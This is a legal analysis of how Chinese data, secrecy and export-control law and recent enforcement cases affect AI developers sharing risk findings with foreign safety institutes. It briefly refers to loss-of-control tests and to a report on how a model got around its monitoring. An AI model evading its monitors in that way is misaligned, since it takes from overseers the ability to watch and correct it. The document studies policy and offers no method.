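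In Case A, the private company can probably send its warning to the UK AI Security Institute without approval under Article 36, because the institute has no enforcement powers. The final law covers volunteered data too, so it makes no difference that the institute never asked for the warning. Sending less reduces the risk under most of the other rules but makes little difference here, because even a one-line email is data. The company would need approval to send even the shortest message to the EU AI Office. For CAISI, the company should seek approval or accept a real risk that officials would treat the whole Department of Commerce as the recipient.

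In Case B, Article 36 forbids the company to give the logs to the foreign cybercrime police without approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law separately restricts handing over the users' details, and the 2018 law also applies because the police want evidence for a criminal investigation. The lawful route is for the police to request the logs from the Chinese authorities through judicial assistance. The company can preserve the logs in the meantime so that they are still available if the request succeeds.

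The company may still help the servers' owner repair the damage, because the owner is not an authority, but the owner might pass what it receives to the police. Zhou and colleagues warn that a Chinese company can break Article 36 by providing data to an authority through a foreign affiliate. Officials might apply the same reasoning if the company knew that the owner was collecting the logs for the police. The company would be safer if it sent only the technical details needed for the repair and recorded why it sent them. The police can still obtain the traces that the agent left on the owner's servers, because those traces were never stored in China.

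### Publishing to everyone

A developer that publishes a warning on its website does not seem to need approval under Article 36, even though foreign police and regulators can read it. The article restricts only "providing" data to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. Article 3 of the same law lists "provision" and "disclosure" of data as separate activities, which suggests that publishing data is different from providing it to a particular recipient.

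The argument is weaker if a company posts a document online the day after a foreign regulator asks for it. Chinese officials could reasonably call that an evasion, and under the 2026 regulations they might also see it as helping an investigation that the Ministry of Justice had blocked. The argument also does not cover a report that the company files with a foreign agency and the agency then publishes, because the company has already provided the data to the agency.

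Publication also suits some information much better than the rest. In Case A, the company could publish a general statement that its unreleased model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and the British institute would learn of it at the same time as everyone else. The company could not responsibly publish the sample outputs that prove the claim. In Case B, the company could publish the weakness in the agent's safeguards after fixing it, but not logs full of other people's personal data.

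## How technology export controls reach AI know-how

China controls the export of certain technical knowledge whoever the recipient is, so a company that has complied with the rules on state secrets, data export and dealings with foreign authorities may still need a licence. The part of a developer's evidence most likely to count as technology under these controls is the sample outputs that it could not responsibly publish.

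### The export catalogue and the Export Control Law

China has two export control regimes. The older one is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, in force since 2002. The export catalogue based on them protects China's economic advantages as well as its security. Over the years, it has covered both satellite technology and the making of traditional xuan paper.

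The second regime is the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. It covers military products, nuclear items and dual-use items, as well as technical data related to any of these. Dual-use items are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. MOFCOM keeps a dual-use list and, with the customs administration, a catalogue of items that need a licence. The two agencies issued the catalogue's 2026 edition on 31 December 2025. The dual-use list does not seem to name AI models, but it includes technology for working with some dangerous pathogens.

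The Export Control Law can also cover items that are not on the control list. Article 9 allows temporary controls on such items for up to two years. Article 12 requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by officials that it might endanger national security, be used for terrorism or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A working pathogen protocol would probably meet this test.

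Article 32 forbids anyone in China to send "export control-related information" abroad if doing so might endanger national security and interests. The law doesn't define the phrase. It most naturally means information about licences, customers and end uses, but an official could also apply it to a test report showing that a model exceeds a control threshold.

Under the Export Control Law, an exporter without a licence also faces a fine when nobody has paid for the technology. The fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan if the exporter had little or no turnover from the export. The older regulations set fines as a multiple of illegal income, which suits sales better than unpaid exchanges between laboratories.

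### Briefings, reports, methods and visits

Article 2 of the technology regulations defines an export as a transfer of technology from inside China to outside, through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. It lists patent transfers and licences, transfers of technical secrets, technical services and "other" transfers. An unpaid transfer can count, since cooperation can be free. But an export must transfer technology, which a statement that a model is dangerous does not normally do.

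The Export Control Law covers both sending a controlled item out of China and providing one to a foreign organisation or person, even within China. A Chinese engineer could therefore export controlled technology by sharing it with a foreign visitor in Shanghai.

In October 2025, MOFCOM put controls on rare earth technology and defined "export" to include exchanges, gifts, exhibitions, testing, teaching, joint research, employment and consulting. A month later, it suspended the controls for a year. They never applied to AI, but they show that the ministry can define "export" broadly enough to include an unpaid seminar.

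| Form of sharing | Technology regulations | Export Control Law |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing that a capability exists | Not an export of technology | Not an export of technology |
| Report with scores and a general description | Probably not | Probably not |
| Detailed test method | Yes, and needs a licence if the catalogue restricts the method | Yes, if the method is a dual-use item or meets the Article 12 test |
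| Foreign visit to a laboratory in China | Doubtful until the know-how leaves China | Yes, if the visitor receives controlled technology |
| Model weights sent abroad | Yes | Only if the model is a listed item or meets the Article 12 test |

The content of a disclosure matters more than its format. An engineer who explains each step of an attack in a briefing transfers as much know-how as a written manual would, while a long report may contain nothing a reader could use.

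### Licences and how long they take

The regulations divide technology into three classes. Nobody may export prohibited technology, and the regulations provide no procedure for exceptions. Exporters need a licence for restricted technology. For freely exportable technology, they only have to register the contract, which is valid even without registration.

The licence procedure for restricted technology assumes a commercial deal:

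1. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who review the application with the science authorities and have 30 working days to decide.
2. If they agree, they issue a letter of intent. The exporter may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party before receiving it.
3. The exporter negotiates and signs a contract.
4. The exporter submits the contract, and the authorities have 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect only when they issue the licence.

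The two official stages total nine weeks, excluding the negotiation. A dual-use licence can take just as long, up to 45 working days, but has only one stage. The ban on early negotiation is particularly awkward for safety work, because a laboratory and a foreign institute would need to discuss a method in some detail to find out whether it was worth sharing.

### AI in the catalogue from 2020 to 2025

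AI became prominent in the catalogue with a revision in August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The revision restricted technology for recommending content based on personal data, which gave the Chinese government a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. It also restricted speech synthesis and AI interfaces that understand spoken commands.

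The same revision added several cybersecurity technologies that matter more for AI risk information. Under "information countermeasures", it restricted techniques for finding vulnerabilities, writing and planting malicious code, and tracing cyberattacks. None of these entries mentions or excludes AI. A test method that gets a model to find unknown software flaws is arguably a technique for finding vulnerabilities.

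The December 2023 edition shortened the catalogue from 164 items to 134 and added technologies such as lidar, human gene editing and crop breeding. The July 2025 revision dealt mainly with battery materials and metal processing. As of summer 2026, the catalogue still had no entry for large language models. Neither revision seems to have removed the cybersecurity entries, however, so the catalogue could still restrict a method for testing a model's cyber skills.

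### The draft of 16 October 2026

Announcement No. 48 from MOFCOM and the science ministry proposes 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. According to MOFCOM's published answers to reporters, the ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The annex to the announcement sets out the entries, and the ones closest to AI safety are these:

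| Technology | Proposed treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | The technology itself |
| Large models trained on China's core data and offered as a service | Prohibited | Any size |
| Agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | High performance |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Restricted | The technology itself |
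| Large models trained on important data | Restricted | Any size |
| The largest or most capable models | Restricted | 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | Set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |

The widely reported thresholds for large models are correct, and meeting any one of them is enough for the controls to apply. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, gives the same three figures as Rong Zhihui's Chinese magazine article *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球, 2026). Rong also gives thresholds for agents. One is the ability to break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the subtasks. Others include running at least 60 agents together and choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools.

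Token Runner explains that the top-ten threshold refers to mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model can therefore become restricted, or stop being restricted, because other companies release theirs. An unreleased model normally has no public ranking, so its status would depend on its size, training computation and data. The computation threshold is almost the same as California's under SB 53, so a Chinese developer that has to report incidents in California would probably also have a restricted model at home. However, reporting an incident does not transfer the model, and the two rules do not conflict directly.

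The cyber entries come closest to a dangerous-capability finding. MOFCOM explained that malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure or sensitive government systems, and could threaten "the common security of humanity" if non-state groups obtained it. This risk of misuse is a reason to keep an attack method from spreading, but not to conceal from other governments that the danger exists.

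The annex does not mention safety evaluations or elicitation techniques, so an evaluation method is covered only if it also counts as one of the listed technologies. A cyber test quite likely does, because the instructions, tools and supporting software that help a model find vulnerabilities are useful to attackers as well as testers. A test of whether a model tries to escape monitoring does not clearly fit any of the listed technologies.

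A company in Beijing that wanted to share a restricted cyber test abroad might need both a technology licence and a security assessment, because the city treats data about technologies in the export catalogue as important data. If the company had to get them one after the other, the official time limits would total 102 working days, or about 20 weeks.

### Open release and online access

The draft does not cover technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Caixin (2026), in *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术), reports that models developers have already released are not controlled, while later releases qualify for an automatic licence. According to MOFCOM, this licence would let companies export almost as soon as they file.

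The ministry has not named any models, but Rong has judged how the restriction applies to several. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would not be restricted, although both models exceed 2 trillion parameters. Nor would DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it is closed and above the size limit.

Online access is treated even more leniently because MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers can use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) without this counting as a technology export. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud may qualify for an automatic licence.

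Under MOFCOM's statement on APIs, a foreign institute could run its own safety tests on a restricted Chinese model through an API without either side needing a technology licence. The developer would keep the weights and reveal nothing about how it built the model. However, the statement covers only restricted models. A developer could not safely rely on it if the model had been trained on core data, or if officials considered the model to be malicious-code technology.

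The draft would also require only an automatic licence to publish weights openly, but might require an ordinary one to send them to a single testing institute for use on its own servers. For a dangerous model, this is backwards from a safety point of view. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because foreign developers improve open Chinese models, which helps make up for China's shortage of advanced chips, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points out.

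### Registration before the rules are final

The proposed bans and licences are not yet in force, but a registration duty is. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any technology listed in the draft, including through deals already under way. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and applies in four situations:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology to a foreign party;
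- it licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- the owner of the technology, or whoever controls it, changes to a foreign party;
- MOFCOM specifically requires registration.

The exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list and can consult the ministries if in doubt. On the form, it states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. A warning to a foreign institute fits none of the first three situations. A detailed cyber test method might fit the second situation if the developer gives the institute permission to use it.

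On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately answered questions about the announcement (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). The next day, according to Token Runner, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered to release some of its models openly and license them overseas.

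The registrations took at most six days, far less than the nine weeks for a licence. Both companies already had many foreign users, so the registrations don't show that either needed permission to serve them. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek, whose online services were available abroad before the announcement. Both cases also involved ordinary commercial releases by well-known companies, so they are weak evidence of how officials would treat a request to share a dangerous test method.

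The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026. Token Runner found no final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October, and on 2 November China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The ministries can change any entry before adopting it.

### The summer consultations and the rules on investment and travel

The draft is milder than some options officials discussed beforehand. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* recounts that MOFCOM led closed talks from June 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from simply registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials also considered limiting transfers of key training data and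 foreign downloads of model weights, while keeping online services open.

According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the July discussions included possible limits on overseas access to unreleased models. Such a limit would have blocked the easiest way for a foreign institute to test a model before release, but the October draft did not adopt it.

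Chinese laboratory leaders at the World AI Conference in July, however, reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The report questions whether the open approach is as secure as they think. Their account and the previous one could both be accurate, since officials can ask companies about a restriction without pressing them to adopt it early.

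The State Council's outbound investment regulations took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong describes them as controlling where Chinese AI companies and their shares go, whereas the catalogue identifies the technology that needs protection. Before they took effect, officials had already ordered that Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, be cancelled. A developer might fall under the regulations if it opened a safety laboratory abroad and moved its research there, but sending a warning from China would not be an investment.

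New exit restrictions followed on 15 September 2026. China's exit and entry law already let officials stop citizens from leaving if a central government department decided their departure might endanger national security or interests. A travel ban can keep the people who understand a finding away from closed meetings abroad where foreign experts could question them in detail. It does not make an otherwise lawful email illegal, and an engineer who can't leave the country could still join a video call.

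### Is there an exemption for safety cooperation?

Neither the existing rules nor the published terms of the draft contain an exemption for sharing AI safety information. In its answers, MOFCOM endorses dialogue with other countries on the proliferation of AI and the loss of control over it, and says that AI should always remain under human control. A company could cite these policy statements in a licence application, but not use them in place of a licence.

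Some of the proposed automatic licences might indirectly help Chinese laboratories share AI risk information abroad. They would cover joint research that uses foreign resources and participation in international standard-setting, so a laboratory might present a joint testing exercise as joint research, or contribute a test method to a standards committee. MOFCOM also promises more support for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China initiated, if the exports serve training, technology sharing or rule-making. This support could help a foreign institute only if its country had joined the organization.

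Under the draft, restricted biomedical technologies would qualify for automatic licences when a public health emergency or humanitarian relief requires the export. The AI part of the draft has no similar provision. Since the drafters provided for emergencies in biomedicine, they either did not consider an AI emergency or chose not to include one.

Foreign export controls offer a closer model. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, restricts technology for developing hacking software. China is not a member. In 2017 the members exempted information about vulnerabilities and cyber incidents when it is shared with the people responsible for fixing them or coordinating a response. A similar clause in the Chinese catalogue could let a developer send a restricted cyber method to a safety institute without waiting nine weeks. Prohibited technology would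 stay barred from export unless the clause covered it too.

### A warning and the know-how behind it

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This is useful because it separates know-how, which lets a recipient reproduce a capability, from a warning that the capability exists. The definition does not bind Chinese officials, but the Chinese regulations rest on a similar idea, since they control transfers of technology and not statements about it.

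The practical test is what a competent engineer could do with the message. If the developer says only "Our model found a way into a common type of industrial network", the engineer can do little more than start looking. If the developer also names the network product, the engineer has much less to search. If it adds the prompts, the tools and a successful transcript, the engineer can repeat the attack the same day.

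Even the first sentence could help a rival decide what to research, as Thurnherr warns about test results in general. That is a fair reason for a company to be careful, but not to treat the sentence as an export. If every useful hint counted as technology, companies would need licences for press releases about their benchmark scores, and nothing in the catalogue or MOFCOM's explanations suggests that they do. Officials who wanted to keep such a hint in China would have to use the secrecy or espionage laws instead.

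A more serious difficulty is that a warning without evidence may not convince a foreign institute, and the best evidence is often the method or the sample outputs. The developer can partly avoid this problem by giving the institute API access and naming the general area to test. The institute's own experts can then produce the evidence abroad, where Chinese export rules restrict them much less.

Providing access through an API may not avoid the controls entirely. A developer that explains which prompts to use is still supplying the method. If the model answers with working attack code or a pathogen protocol, Chinese officials might say that the developer has provided controlled technology through the model. MOFCOM's statement concerns exports of model technology and does not settle whether a particular answer needs its own licence.

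### Cases A and C under the export rules

In Case A, the private company does not need a technology licence, now or under the draft, to send the UK AI Security Institute a warning and the scores, because neither would let the institute reproduce the capability. The interim registration duty does not apply either, because the company is not selling or licensing any technology.

The full method is different, and its treatment depends on what the model can do:

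| What the company wants to send | Existing rules | If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Method for finding software vulnerabilities | Probably restricted | Restricted |
| Method for generating malicious code | Probably restricted | Prohibited |
| Detailed pathogen protocol | Probably needs a dual-use licence | May be prohibited |
| API access to the model | Probably not a technology export | Not a model export if the model is in the restricted class |
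| Weights, for use on the institute's servers | Free unless another control applies | Restricted if the model meets a threshold |

The draft would ban the export of certain technologies for working with pathogenic microorganisms. The ban would cover any protocol that matched one of the listed technologies, even if a chatbot had written it. The dual-use rules would probably cover such a protocol even without the ban.

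The company's best course under the export rules is to send the warning at once, offer API access, and apply for a licence only if the institute can't confirm the danger by itself. This order also suits an emergency, because the company sends the information that needs a licence last.

In Case C, the export rules restrict the laboratory's findings less than the secrecy rules do, because the findings describe how several models behaved and not a technology that anyone could copy from the report. The test method is also easier to share than a cyber method would be, because no entry in the draft plainly covers tests for loss of control. An exception might be a report that explained how a model got around its monitoring in enough detail for someone to do the same to other systems.

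Unlike the company in Case A, the laboratory could not offer the US government API access, because the models belong to other companies. Each company would have to open its own API to American testers, and officials might want a say in whether it does.

The recipient's nationality matters less under the export catalogue than under the Export Control Law. The draft catalogue applies to every country, but MOFCOM can direct dual-use controls at a particular country. In August 2026 it tightened the controls on drone-related items for the United States, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. It could do the same with a method for testing AI agents if it put the method on the dual-use list. For now, the ministry in Case C could give the US government a summary of the loss-of-control results without a technology licence if it had the necessary approval under the secrecy rules.

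## How Chinese authorities have enforced these rules

The legal texts give officials considerable discretion, for instance over whether an unmarked document is secret. The best-known enforcement cases show how officials have used that discretion, but they are only indirect evidence of how officials would treat AI risk information. The cases concern oil data, paid consultancy, chatbot users' queries, the sale of a company and a software flaw. Officials did not punish anyone in these cases for warning about the dangers of an AI system.

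### Xue Feng and the oil database

Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China, went to prison over data that officials may have classified only after his employer, the Colorado consultancy IHS Energy, bought it. In 2005 he helped IHS buy a database of 32,115 oil wells and prospecting sites, most owned by the state-controlled company PetroChina, according to CECC's *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010). Citing the verdict, ABC7 Chicago's *Chinese court sentences US geologist to 8 years* (2010) reports that a Chinese company originally prepared the database for PetroChina's parent and that IHS paid $228,500 for it.

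Chinese agents detained Xue in November 2007. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison and a fine of 200,000 yuan. The manager who had arranged the sale with him received the same sentence, and two researchers at PetroChina-affiliated institutes received two and a half years each. An appeal court upheld Xue's sentence in February 2011. He left prison in April 2015, and China deported him the same day, according to Dui Hua (2015), an American human rights foundation that had campaigned for his release.

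According to the Dui Hua Foundation's statement on the appeal, *Beijing Court Upholds Verdict Against American Geologist on State Secrets Charge* (2011), the information was classified after it was purchased. Dui Hua researcher Joshua Rosenzweig gave the same account a little more tentatively in China Economic Review's *US geologist gets 8 years under state secrets law*, qualifying it with "As I understand it." The court cited the national secrecy administration as saying that the information was classified as secret or confidential, but press accounts of the verdict give no date for the classification.

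Officials may have classified the database after the sale, which would be fully retroactive classification. Or the secrecy administration may have advised investigators that the data already matched an item on a secrecy list, much as Article 53 of the current law allows. In that case, officials would have been applying an existing rule late. The difference matters legally, but it would not have helped Xue, who believed the database was an ordinary commercial product. The verdict also covered gathering "intelligence", which does not need to be classified.

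Xue argued that oil companies in other countries publish this kind of data. His lawyer told the Taipei Times (2011) that the appeal court rejected this argument and asserted the government's authority to classify material. According to CECC, Chinese courts cannot question an agency's decision that something is a state secret, and the trial court gave few details of the harm the sale had caused. An engineer on trial for warning a foreign institute could therefore not count on the judges to weigh the warning's benefits against its harms.

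IHS fared much better than its employee. Its spokesman said the Chinese authorities had never notified the company of any wrongdoing, and in 2011 it was still operating in China and selling the data. This fits an attempt to frighten the people inside China who supply such information better than an attempt to keep the information from foreigners. An AI developer's employee who sends a warning may likewise face prison even if the employer and the recipient face nothing.

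Xue spent more than two and a half years in custody before he was sentenced, including over a year without access to a lawyer. He told American consular officials that interrogators had burned him with cigarettes.

Xue's case is still an imperfect guide to Case A. His employer bought a large, detailed dataset about a strategic resource, whereas the company in Case A would give away a short warning. The court also sentenced Xue before the 2010 version of the State Secrets Law took effect, and the current rules are more exact about who may classify information and when.

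Another case from the same period shows how easily officials could start or stop treating commercial information as a state secret. In July 2009 the authorities accused four employees of the mining company Rio Tinto of stealing state secrets, shortly after the company withdrew from a $19.5 billion deal with a Chinese state-owned firm. A month later they reduced the accusation to bribery and infringement of trade secrets. One of the four, the Australian Stern Hu, still received a ten-year sentence.

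### Capvision and its experts

In May 2023 state security officers raided the Shanghai, Beijing, Suzhou and Shenzhen offices of Capvision, a consultancy that pays specialists to answer clients' questions. State television explained the case in a prime-time programme, translated in The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision*. According to the programme, Capvision had a network of more than 300,000 experts and received over $70 million from foreign companies between 2017 and 2020. Some of the foreign clients allegedly had close ties to governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies.

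The programme described two of the experts. Han, a senior researcher at a large state-owned company, had a classified post and was not allowed to take outside work. He nevertheless gave more than a hundred consultations, mostly for foreign clients, and downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's network. A court sentenced him to six years in prison. Lei, who had done postdoctoral research with a defence company, answered a client's questions about the inventory of a military aircraft and was charged with illegally supplying sensitive information.

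Han should have known he was taking a risk, so his case is weak evidence of how the authorities treat people who share information in good faith. The secrecy department found that he had supplied three state secrets, 18 commercial secrets and 13 pieces of "intelligence". If that count is right, intelligence outnumbered state secrets by more than four to one, which suggests that this loosely defined category matters in practice as well as in the text of Article 111.

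Officials cited the counter-espionage law as a basis for action against consultancies, but the broadcasts did not specify the penalty for Capvision. A Foreign Ministry spokesman told reporters that the raid served "national security and development interests", according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2023). The term "development interests" covers economic loss as well as espionage. Space War (2023) reported that Capvision publicly accepted that it had failed in its duty to protect national security and called the raids a wake-up call for its industry. A raided company has strong reasons to agree with the police, so the statement is poor evidence that the accusations were true.

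Much of the official criticism was about Capvision's procedures. Project managers decided for themselves whether a question was sensitive, and the legal department saw only some of the requests. A developer that recorded a proper legal review before sending a warning abroad would at least avoid this complaint.

The programme also criticised Capvision for advising experts to answer sensitive questions with "examples and analogies". This limits how much a sender gains by being vague. Leaving out the details of a test helps if the recipient can't reconstruct them, but if the message contains hints that let the recipient work them out, officials may see that as evasion.

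The case also gives more reason to distinguish an unsolicited warning to a foreign institute from a series of paid reports. In both the Xue and Capvision cases, payment gave the authorities a simple explanation of motive, though it is not what makes the disclosure illegal.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and their users' data

The data export rules have led to at least one reported investigation of AI developers, which began with a foreign company's publication. On 10 September 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of illicit distillation, or improperly collecting answers from its model Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic said the companies had relayed their customers' requests to Claude. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges.

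Less than two weeks later, The Information reported that the CAC was investigating two of the seven companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, over the possible leak of user data. Its article, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) adds that some of the queries contained information about military sites, and that the authorities want to know whether the transfers broke China's data laws. The CAC had summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. By 22 September it had not decided on any penalty.

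According to one of the journalists who broke the story, the CAC concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The regulator does not seem to have chosen its targets by volume, since Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the exchanges, against about 23 million for Moonshot and 12 million for DeepSeek. Officials may have cared most about what the users in those examples had revealed, or Anthropic may have given them better evidence against Moonshot and DeepSeek.

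The investigation is a reason for the company in Case B to delete users' prompts, as well as their personal details, from the logs. A user may have typed something about a military site or a government office, and the company may not notice it among thousands of lines.

The company should also find out what the recipient plans to publish. Anthropic's report alerted the Chinese regulator to transfers that, by Anthropic's account, Moonshot had made without telling its users. A foreign safety institute that published a Chinese company's warning in full could likewise draw the regulator's attention to the company, even if the institute meant well. Agreeing in advance on what to publish would reduce this risk, although a government institute may be legally required to disclose some information despite any agreement.

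### The order to unwind the Manus purchase

Manus is an AI agent company that a Chinese team founded. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and its owners dissolved the original Chinese company. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese officials then took a little under four months to stop the deal:

1. In January 2026 a MOFCOM spokesman announced a review of whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment, according to China Daily. The spokesman also reminded companies to follow the law on cross-border data transfers.
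2. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders to Beijing and questioned them about foreign investment rules. Officials then told them that they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).
3. On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office for foreign investment security review had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to revoke it. The whole announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), takes up one sentence and gives no reasons.

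The legal basis was a set of measures from 2021. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the review, which covers foreign investment in military fields and foreign control of companies in other important fields, including information technology. Control includes the ability to influence a company's technology or staff, even with a minority of the shares. Officials have 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, and they can extend the special review. They can approve a deal, attach conditions to it or prohibit it, and they can reverse a completed deal.

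Export controls had gaps that the security review does not, although they look like the more natural tool for keeping technology in China. The export catalogue had no entry for AI agents, and export controls do not include the power to undo a completed purchase, as Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) points out. The security review has a broad test of effect on national security and needs no list of technologies. The draft catalogue of October 2026 would fill part of the gap in export controls by adding entries for advanced agents.

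The order gives no reasons, so accounts of the motive are informed guesses. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks officials objected to losing Chinese technology, data and talent to an American competitor, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese regulation. Morgan Lewis adds that a successful sale would have given other founders a method to copy. Both explanations are plausible, and neither concerns sharing safety information.

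The order worked even though Manus had left China. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. The news that Manus would operate independently again came in August, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Morgan Lewis explains that China's leverage in such cases comes from what the parties still have in China, such as suppliers, customers, staff and family.

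Like the outbound investment rules, the security review could not stop the warning in Case A. The Manus order matters more to a Chinese developer that hopes to protect its safety researchers by moving them to Singapore. Staff there could lawfully share much of what they discover in Singapore, but officials may still treat knowledge that the team built up in China as Chinese. Researchers who return to China for a meeting or a family visit may also be unable to leave again.

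The Manus case also shows how little a company can learn from the rules that officials cite at the start. In January MOFCOM listed three bodies of law, but in April the NDRC used another. The NDRC had never publicly used this review mechanism before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. People who followed Chinese policy could foresee the objection, but not which law it would rest on. Trivium had predicted in January that Beijing would intervene, because the sale of a prominent Chinese AI company to Meta was an obvious target.

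### Travel limits on AI staff

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state-owned companies. In 2026 officials extended these restrictions to private AI companies. Leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg reports summarised by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026). In September officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for a short holiday.

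These are approval requirements, not a general ban, and they reportedly apply only to people whose work officials consider important to national security. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that the government plans to add more names over time. The exit rules that took effect on 15 September provide a clearer legal basis by allowing exit bans on people who may endanger China's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). All the details about individuals come from unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people are affected or what share of trips officials refuse.

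The requirement is reportedly meant to stop valuable technical knowledge from leaving China, and the loss of Manus to Meta increased concern about this. But it applies to a closed safety meeting in London as well as a job interview in California.

Unlike in the criminal cases, officials can withhold travel approval without proving or even suspecting an offence. If an engineer's email to a foreign institute annoyed the authorities, they might refuse the engineer's next trip, or a spouse's, without bringing a charge that a lawyer could contest. No report describes officials using the power this way, and such a refusal would be very hard to document.

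### Telling foreigners before the ministry

The closest precedent for sharing a safety warning abroad is a 2021 case involving Log4j, a free software component used in a vast number of programs. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found that attackers could take control of computers through Log4j, and the company told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry heard about the flaw from a third party, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspends Alibaba Cloud partnership*. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in sharing information on cyber threats, the South China Morning Post reported, citing Chinese media. The ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had not reported the flaw promptly to the government. It did not object to the company telling the foundation, and the vulnerability rules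 allow companies to tell a foreign organization about a flaw in a product it provides. The penalty was mild compared with a prison sentence or a large fine, but it gave Chinese security teams a reason to report serious flaws to the ministry before someone else does.

### Cases that the public never sees

This evidence is selective. State television broadcast the Capvision case, with interviews with Han and Lei, to warn other experts. The court tried Xue behind closed doors, and his case became public two years after his detention, when the Associated Press reported on it. The CAC investigation and most of the travel limits are known only through unnamed sources. A court could have convicted an engineer of sending an AI test result abroad without anyone outside China learning what the result was.

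A handful of famous prosecutions can make punishment seem more likely than it is. When a Chinese researcher tells a foreign colleague about a dangerous result and nothing happens, nobody reports it as a case. Nobody can calculate the risk of punishment from the prosecutions alone without knowing how many people share sensitive information each year. The lack of a known AI safety case is also ambiguous, because officials may tolerate warnings about AI risks or people may not send them.

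### Strategic loss or unpredictable risk

One way to read the record is that officials act when something valuable to China reaches foreigners, and mostly leave other information alone. On another reading, nobody can tell in advance what officials will object to, so careful people share nothing. The cases give each reading some support:

| Case | What foreigners received or would have received | Who stood to gain | Could those involved have foreseen trouble? |
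|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Feng | Locations and reserves of oil wells | IHS, which resold the data | Doubtful, if officials classified the data afterwards |
| Han, for Capvision | Files from a state-owned company | Han, Capvision and its clients | Yes, because he held a classified post |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Users' queries, some about military sites | The two companies, which wanted Claude's answers | Probably, if they sent users' data abroad without telling them |
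| Manus | A Chinese team's technology and skills | Meta and the owners of Manus | Yes as to the objection, hardly as to the legal basis |
| Alibaba Cloud | A flaw in widely used software | Everyone who used the software | Probably, since the ministry had issued rules on such flaws |

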